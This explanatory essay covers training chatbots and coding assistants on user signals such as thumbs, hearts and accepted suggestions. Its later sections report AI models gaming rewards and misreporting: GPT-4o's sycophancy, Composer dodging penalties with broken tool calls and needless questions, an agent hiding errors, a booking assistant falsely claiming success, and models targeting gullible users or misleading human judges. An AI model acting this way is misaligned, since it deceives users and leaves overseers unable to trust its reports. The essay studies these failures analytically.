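Differences between smaller areas were even larger. For comparable incidents, reporting rates were about three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in parts of Queens. People tended to report faster in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in those with more college graduates. Over 900,000 requests from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, though some demographic patterns differed.

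Reporting delays add to repair delays. In New York, the most dangerous incidents typically took two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Raw counts would have been a poor way to tell which areas were under-reporting, because areas with higher estimated reporting rates had slightly fewer known incidents per tree.

Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on August 4, 2020, so the researchers knew roughly when the damage had occurred and could compare predicted reporting delays with actual ones. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing kinds of incident than at predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

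Many people pass a fallen tree in the street, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's response. Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment. The closest chatbot equivalent is an error that many users receive, such as a wrong tax deadline. After the first complaint, the developer confirms the error and looks at everyone else who received it. If 100 of 5,000 later readers complained, *t* for that error is 2%, because all 5,000 had a wrong answer. The developer could then use 2% for similar errors, but the method can't start until somebody complains.

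### Using one clear signal to interpret the rest

Some signals are rare but have a fairly certain meaning, like a press of Twitter's "See less often" button. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and used these presses to infer how more common actions, such as clicks and replies, relate to value.

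Suppose that 2% of people who don't value a notification press the button. If 1,000 people reply to notifications and one of them also presses the button, then about 50 of the 1,000 (1 ÷ 0.02) didn't value the notification, so a reply indicates value about 95% of the time. This is inverse propensity weighting again, and it requires an estimate of the 2%. The researchers derived theirs by comparing notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

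They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. Starting from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification, a click raised the estimate to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%. In a version that ignored the link between clicking and pressing "See less often", a click lowered it to 32%. People often click to find out what a notification is about before rejecting it, so that version wrongly counted clicks as evidence of dislike. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake with users who ask a follow-up question before pressing thumbs-down.

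The results are plausible, but Milli and colleagues tested them mainly by checking whether the order of the signals made sense, not by asking users. The method also assumes that the model includes everything other than value that affects whether users press the button. If a warm tone makes users less likely to press thumbs-down and the model omits tone, the warm answer will again look too good. A thumbs-down is also a less clear signal than "See less often", since users also complain about correct refusals.

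### Interaction-grounded learning

A related method can be used when the meaning of most signals isn't known in advance. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), a program tries actions and learns which reactions indicate success. This version assumes everyone reacts to success the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets reactions vary between users and distinguishes three hidden states: satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied.

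Suppose an app shows a user one of ten images at random, and a second program estimates from the user's reaction which image it was. If the user ignores whatever appears, the reaction gives no clue, and each image remains 10% likely. If the reaction raises the probability of the image actually shown above 20%, the program classifies the user as having cared about it, whether they liked or disliked it. This threshold, twice the original probability, works if users are indifferent to more than half of randomly chosen images.

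A definitely negative signal, such as a dislike, then helps to separate dissatisfaction from satisfaction. Each dislike gets a weight of 1/α, where α is the reporting rate *t*, the chance that a dissatisfied user sends a dislike. The developer has to choose this rate.

On logs from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, a version without the dissatisfied state treated strong negative reactions as successes and led to about 34% more dislikes than the company's hand-designed reward. The three-state version performed about as well as the hand-designed reward and produced about 8% fewer dislikes than a system trained on clicks.

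In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried a two-state version on chatbot answers. For each of 20,000 questions, a large model wrote one good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad ones. The large model also played a satisfied or dissatisfied user and commented on each answer. The program used these comments to learn to choose good answers, without seeing which were good. However, every simulated user commented, so the test didn't involve silence. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interactions with several steps and feedback at the end.

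The method assumes that a given user expresses dissatisfaction in the same way whatever the app shows them. A user who complains about bad answers when they are curt but not when they are warm violates this assumption. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content, and say that the problem is intractable if that dependence is unrestricted.

### What has been tried on language models

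| Measurement | Main cost | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of silent responses | About 1,500 expert judgements for each rate | Potts and Sudhof used AI auditors on chatbot conversations |
| Random rating requests | Interrupting users and pursuing those who refuse | Researchers have surveyed and interviewed chatbot users, but those who refused remain unmeasured |
| Easier complaints for a random group | Running two versions of the product, plus an audit | A proposal by analogy with other product experiments |
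| Two complaint channels | Matching reports and checking for false ones | Theodoro counted agents' unlogged actions, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimated undiscovered prompt changes; counting dissatisfied users this way is a proposal |
| Repeat reports | Grouping users who received the same error | A proposal by analogy with city service requests |
| One clear signal | Showing some responses at random | Zhang and colleagues tested interaction-grounded learning with simulated users; the Twitter method is a proposal for chatbots |

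## What happened when companies trained deployed models on user signals?

A company that trains on user signals has to give silence some value, even if it hasn't measured what silence means. Cursor's code-completion model gets a negative reward when a user doesn't accept a suggestion, and zero when it suggests nothing. Meta labelled every message without a reaction as a failure. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, the best-known case of such training going wrong, OpenAI doesn't mention how it treated unrated answers.

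### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trained the model on those key presses.

They wanted fewer useless suggestions. Sometimes nobody could guess the next edit from the code so far, and the model should then stay out of the way. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, had one in 2022 that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor chose to build the decision into the model's reward instead. In the simplified version it published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing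 nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes a suggestion only when it has at least that chance of being accepted. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. For a different threshold *c*, the developer would set the reward to 1 − *c* for an acceptance and −*c* for a rejection. Choosing 25% means judging that one accepted suggestion makes up for the annoyance of three rejected ones.

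The zero reward applies when the model shows no suggestion, not when the user ignores one. A user who ignores a suggestion and keeps typing hasn't accepted it, so every suggestion shown gets a label. The log has no labels for suggestions the model held back. If a model never made a certain kind of suggestion, the log would never show that users had come to want it, which is one reason this kind of training needs some randomness in what the model does.

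The method, called policy gradient, also needs fresh data. It estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average reward, and the estimate is right on average only if the suggestions came from the version being updated. Cursor therefore sends each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

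The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if the old accept rate was 25%, users would have accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model and rejected 750. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead, of which users would accept 253 and reject 537.

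Cursor's competitor Cognition doubts that the accept rate is a good measure. *Windsurf Tab v2* points out that a model can raise it by suggesting only the obvious or, in the extreme, by appearing once an hour. Cursor's reward doesn't encourage this, because a model that holds back a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives up an expected reward of 0.15. But Cursor's two published percentages don't rule out that the model became too timid. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code accepted. It reports 54% more characters per prediction on average, at an unchanged accept rate. In interviews, some users called a model too aggressive and others called the same model not bold enough. Cognition therefore lets each user adjust how aggressive the model is, which is like letting them choose their own *c* in Cursor's reward.

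GitHub got numbers similar to Cursor's in November 2025 without training on user reactions. It had a large reasoning model grade the edits that Copilot proposed, trained on those grades, and used live reactions only to choose between finished versions. Compared with the version it replaced, the winning version showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate and hid them 25.6% less often. The two products had different starting points, so these numbers don't show which method is better. Still, GitHub's result makes Cursor's weaker evidence that the reward needs to include user reactions.

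### Hearts on one message in a thousand

Users of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, can press and hold on a message to add a heart. They do so on about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives three reasons Meta chose to train on this "love" reaction. At Meta's scale, 0.1% of messages is plenty of data, a heart is easy to interpret, and people who gave hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Thumbs-up was more weakly associated with staying, and thumbs-down was associated with leaving. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and return, without the hearted messages causing them to return.

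The reward model learned from a million examples, of which 100,000 had a heart and the rest got the label 0. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% inflates the predicted probabilities, as with the resampled complaints discussed earlier, though it shouldn't change their order.

Meta had tested whether yes-or-no labels could replace comparisons, using a public dataset of rated pairs. The researchers kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by only about 3%. But raters had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas 999 in 1,000 messages in the chatbot's log have no heart reaction, and most of the good answers must be among them.

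The reward model learned which messages attract hearts. Most of these were encouraging in tone or ended a conversation pleasantly, and some were factual answers that users took to be correct. The model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people give a heart to a refusal. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this hardly helped, so they kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

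The 0.95 correlation between this model's scores and the rate at which live users gave hearts came from having ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once it did.

The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight on the heart score. At each step the chatbot wrote four responses to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. The helpfulness and safety rewards, which came from paid annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

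| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rates were about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 per million prompts. The smaller gain is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent when many came from the same people. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

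The paper describes the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages aren't very meaningful here, since only differences between such scores count. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's difference of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version. The loss is real, though a user might not notice it from one answer to the next.

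The tone became noticeably bubblier, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version began saying goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it replied each time with a farewell and good wishes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

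People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well. The farewell and the heart have a common cause, but a classifier learns only that they occur together. Labeling silence as 0 made this worse. A useful question mid-conversation rarely gets a heart, so it counts as a failure, and a chatbot can avoid such failures by ending the conversation.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone.

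The reward model accurately predicted the increase in hearts. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margin of error of the live results. Users did give more hearts to answers that were less helpful and less safe by annotators' standards, so a more accurate predictor of hearts wouldn't have prevented the problem. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye is rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. For screening new versions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends combining the heart score with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

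### Meta's social characters

Another team at Meta tried more signals and came to trust them less. Nie and colleagues built 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict five user actions: sending another message within ten minutes, giving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. As described earlier, an action that didn't occur got the label 0, which meant treating anyone who left for more than ten minutes as disappointed.

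In a small study, the predictions of continued chat and of thumbs-up largely favored the same versions as the reward model trained on paid comparisons. But the researchers found four biases that made the signals unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

They call one of these delayed feedback. Users often don't react to a clarifying question but do give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows it. Suppose 90% of users are happy with a clarifying question, and one in 1,000 of those gives it a thumbs-up. Suppose also that 60% are happy with a long answer based on a guess, and one in 100 of those gives it a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rates are 0.09% and 0.6%, so the classifier scores the guess much higher. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs models favoured wordy responses over questions.

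The bias towards endings caused the general chatbot's goodbyes. Users gave a thumbs-up when conversations were closing, amid phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night". The researchers connect this with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed considerably between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the use, without learning anything about response quality. Finally, the classifiers relied too much on the mood of earlier messages, and if a user was already pleased, they gave a high score to whatever the character said next.

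The twelfth version, V12, failed. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's. For V12 this win rate was 70.7% on conversations from ordinary users, where 50–65% was normal, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long live test, the share of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05%), and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions.

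The paper attributes this to a reward model that had overfitted to user traffic, so the chatbot had begun producing responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The paper doesn't say V12 was trained on thumbs, and the experiment shouldn't be read as a test of them. But it did show how far a policy could be optimized beyond the point where a reward model learned from the same product's data was reliable. Afterwards the team treated win rates above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

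Removing the emojis was harder than correcting the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from responses before scoring them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues settled on a smaller role for user signals. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate responses, reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Predictions of whether the user will keep chatting and whether they will give a thumbs-up contribute to this ranking, but the team doesn't use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

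Ranking removes some of the biases because all the candidates answer the same prompt in the same conversation. The purpose of the conversation and the user's earlier mood are therefore the same for each candidate and largely cancel out. The biases towards wordy answers and farewells remain, because candidates differ in length and in whether they say goodbye. Ranking limits the effect of these biases because it can pick only from responses that an existing model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can push the chatbot step by step towards responses no earlier version would have written. Meta's general chatbot also learned from the best of four responses, but it repeated this for about 10,000 steps and wrote new candidates as it changed.

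The team kept learning from live use. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. Only the prompts had to be recent, as the rewards could still come mainly from paid comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI wrote a week after the release that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

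The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and a change to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as "an additional reward signal". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of these suspected causes.

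Changes to a reward can be harmless separately and harmful together. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.20 below a frank one. The thumbs signal scores it 0.15 higher than the frank one, and some other change adds 0.10. The flattering answer still scores 0.05 lower with only the thumbs signal and 0.10 lower with only the other change, but 0.05 higher with both. If the two answers start out equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.02, the trained model gives the flattering answer 92% of the time with both changes, compared with 8% with the thumbs signal alone. Testing each change by itself would miss any interaction of this kind.

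Other accounts put more of the blame on user signals. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

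OpenAI restored a version from late March, but that version was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called too sycophantic. If the extra thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March, but other user signals could have. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to the report, early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they were so popular that engineers kept relying on the signals despite warnings from some staff.

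If that is right, part of the problem was unrelated to users' silence. Differences in how readily users complain mostly cancel out when they choose between two responses, as they do with paid raters. Flattery can still win these comparisons because people may prefer it at the time. Correcting for missing complaints would recover users' opinions accurately but still reward flattery. A developer who wants to avoid this has to measure something else, such as whether the advice turned out well.

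### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The live trial with a small share of users couldn't make up for this, because OpenAI's trials compare versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that learned to flatter from thumbs-ups will also do well in a trial that counts them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

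The people who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the problem, though accounts differ on how close. OpenAI says some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

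OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it approves models. It said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release, even when live trials look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

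OpenAI has published less about the training itself. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It did not give the new reward weights or say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were still part of the reward.

OpenAI kept learning from users. GPT-5, released the same month, has a router that decides whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer its responses and when they switch models by hand, which is a kind of complaint about the router's choice. These signals are probably safer there because a router only picks a model and can't produce flattery itself, and because OpenAI combines them with measured correctness.

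Some users also began to make the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, according to Fortune, but they protested loudly. OpenAI couldn't tell what most users thought from either vocal group, those who denounced GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 or those who later mourned the model.

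### Comparing the cases

| Product | Signal | If the user doesn't react | Role in training | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting a suggestion | Penalty of 0.25 (zero only if the model shows nothing) | Main reward | None for Tab |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Negative label | Secondary reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 | Needless goodbyes, less helpful answers, more safety violations |
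| Meta's characters | Continued chat and thumbs-up | Negative label | Helps to rank candidate responses | Four biases that ruled out direct use |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Not disclosed | Additional reward | Sycophancy, with several suspected causes |

In these cases, user signals did not do less harm when they were a smaller part of the reward. User reactions dominated the reward for Cursor Tab, which has the best reported outcome, and were secondary for the two chatbots that went wrong. A modest weight can still decide the result if the other rewards are nearly equal for a warm answer and a plain one. In Meta's experiment, even a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the goodbyes.

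What silence means in each product explains the difference better. Cursor and Meta both counted a missing reaction as a bad sign. For code suggestions this is nearly always correct, because a programmer who wants the suggested code presses Tab to get it. Leaving a heart gets the user nothing, so a satisfied user has no particular reason to do it. Whether they do depends on the mood and on whether the conversation is ending, both of which a chatbot can influence. A code suggestion can't use a pleasant tone to win programmers over, though they can still accept code with a fault they haven't noticed, which the Tab reward would count as a success.

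Cursor's good record may not extend to larger tasks. When Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code over many steps, Jackson and colleagues found that the model avoided penalties in ways that didn't help users.

The evidence is uneven. All three companies reported success using the same general kind of user reactions that they had trained on or selected by (acceptances, hearts, engagement and preferences). Only Meta, in its experiment with hearts, changed the weight on a user signal while keeping everything else the same, so that experiment is the best evidence that such a signal can itself cause harm. The harm at a weight of 0.1 was small. Nobody has published a comparable experiment for GPT-4o, where the damage was much greater.

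## How can a model draw fewer complaints without getting better?

Meta's chatbot earned some of its extra hearts by saying goodbye too often. A model trained to avoid complaints can also take a shortcut. Ignoring false complaints, the probability of a complaint is *b* · *t*. In this section, *b* is the chance that a response is actually bad, whether or not the user realises it, and *t* is the rate at which users report bad responses. The model can reduce complaints by lowering *t* instead of *b*, since errors that users miss lower *t*.

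### Fewer errors or fewer reports

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers are bad and users report 20% of the bad ones. The table compares two possible results of training. The last column shows what a developer would conclude by counting each complaint five times, based on the reporting rate measured on the old model.

| | Bad answers (*b*) | Reporting rate (*t*) | Complaints | Estimate of *b* with the old weights |
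|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Fewer errors | 20% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Same errors, harder to notice | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |

The model with hard-to-notice errors gets the highest reward, although it gives 50% more bad answers than the model that improved. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help, because the old weights are wrong for the new model. With those weights, the model with hidden errors appears to have improved more than the one that actually did. Choosing each weight by the type of fault protects against a shift between faults the developer has already measured, but not against a new kind of fault that users rarely notice.

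This can happen without any intent on the model's part. Some answers happen to have flaws that readers miss, so they draw fewer complaints, and the optimiser makes similar answers more likely. The process also reinforces itself, because fixing errors earns less reward once they are hard to see. When *t* is 20%, cutting bad answers from 30% to 20% removes two complaints per hundred answers. When *t* is 5%, the same improvement removes only half a complaint per hundred.

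A bad answer becomes a recorded complaint only if the user notices the fault, the user reports it, and the developer's system counts the report. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 80%, *t* is 20%. The warm, apologetic answer from earlier sections makes users less likely to report a fault they notice, and Cursor's coding agent learned to make the system less likely to count a report.

### Composer's missing penalties

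Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions in the five-hour cycle described earlier, and releases each new version only if tests show that nothing is significantly worse. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that the signal is noisy even with data this fresh, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The first two results could mean that the code got better or that its faults got harder to notice, since users keep faulty code and don't complain about it until they find the fault. The test therefore can't distinguish a lower *b* from a lower *t*.

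Cursor did catch two problems in the training. Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands such as "read this file". Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Discarding examples with broken calls can make a model produce more of them. When a genuine attempt at a hard task fails, training makes that kind of attempt less likely and other responses more likely. Broken calls became more likely because training never penalized them. Discarding them also makes the measured failure rate too low. Say Composer gets 900 easy tasks, of which it fails 10%, and 100 hard ones, of which it fails 80%. Its failure rate is 17%. If it issues a broken call on every hard task, Cursor measures only the easy ones and sees a failure rate of 10%,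 while the true rate has risen to 19%. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

Composer could also avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of writing risky code, because part of its reward came from its edits. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth −0.2 on average, while a question is worth 0, and so is the next question. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward should favour editing again once the user has answered, and Composer's never did. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through routine monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

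Cursor Tab's reward also gives zero when the model does nothing. That is about right, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing and has lost nothing. But when a user gives Composer a task and gets a broken command or an unnecessary question, they have lost time and still have the task to do, so zero was too high a reward.

### When users see only part of what happened

Composer's users could at least see that a task wasn't done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback from people who can't. In its main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If a package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

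Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −8 because it takes longer to track down, and a skipped installation 0. A user who sees no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the result at 0.1 × −8 = −0.8. The agent therefore has an incentive to hide the error, which raises the user's valuation from −5 to −0.8 but lowers the true value from −5 to −8. Showing the error would get a higher valuation only if users put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

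Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator is misled by

$$\text{overestimate} = \max(0,\ \text{value the evaluator infers} - \text{true value})$$

and define the underestimate the other way round. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a larger average overestimate and a higher inferred value. It shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller average underestimate but a lower true value. An agent overjustifies when it produces long logs that nobody wants to read because users doubt that a quiet installation worked.

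Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. If one policy is best by the evaluator's judgements but not in reality, and another is best in reality but not by those judgements, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The theorem is about pairwise comparisons, but complaints have the same weakness because users complain about what they believe happened.

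One way to try to correct for this is to model what evaluators believe. In four small simulations where standard training failed, this led to the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the feedback couldn't show how much the user minded the suppression. Lang and colleagues suggest developing better models of belief, letting people question the agent about what it did, or paying for some evaluations with full information. A chatbot's developer often already has that information in tool logs that users never see.

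### Manipulating the few users it works on

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, the method described earlier for separate good and bad labels, and repeated the training with fresh conversations from each new version. When the chatbot acted as a booking assistant and tried to book a ticket, its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark it down for admitting the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

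In another setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Some rewarded encouragement and others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the rest proper advice. These descriptions called the users gullible, but the result also held when the two groups' descriptions differed in other ways.

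It makes sense that 2% is enough. Encouraging everyone would anger most users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can give each group the responses it rewards. The developer would have trouble seeing this in the overall complaint rate. If the susceptible 2% went from complaining in 20% of their conversations to complaining in none, the overall rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, which would look like ordinary progress.

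The researchers tried two main countermeasures. The first was to mix in standard safety data throughout training. Even when this made up to three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on them as the original.

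The second was to use GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge was worse at catching. In the conversations about temptation, the judge caught most of the open encouragement, but the model still learned to encourage people because some borderline examples passed the filter.

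Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance which ones would reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. It does show that if they exist and the model can recognise them, quite simple training can teach it to find them. The same kinds of harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are far weaker than today's.

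### Wrong answers that look right

A model may also make its errors harder to spot even when the evaluator sees the whole answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment most often cited for this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They scored the first with a reward model, trained in one version on general chatbot preferences and in the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the second when its programs passed their two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests.

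The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
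| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, people caught 53% of the wrong answers before training and only 30% after, the same kind of fall in *t* as in the table that opened this section. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests.

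In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 for training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward model never received the story at all. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't measure whether it had, so training could teach it little besides persuasion.

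Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, written reasoning and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human judgements, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. They report that Wen's team considers the limited information part of the design, since human judges also have limited information.

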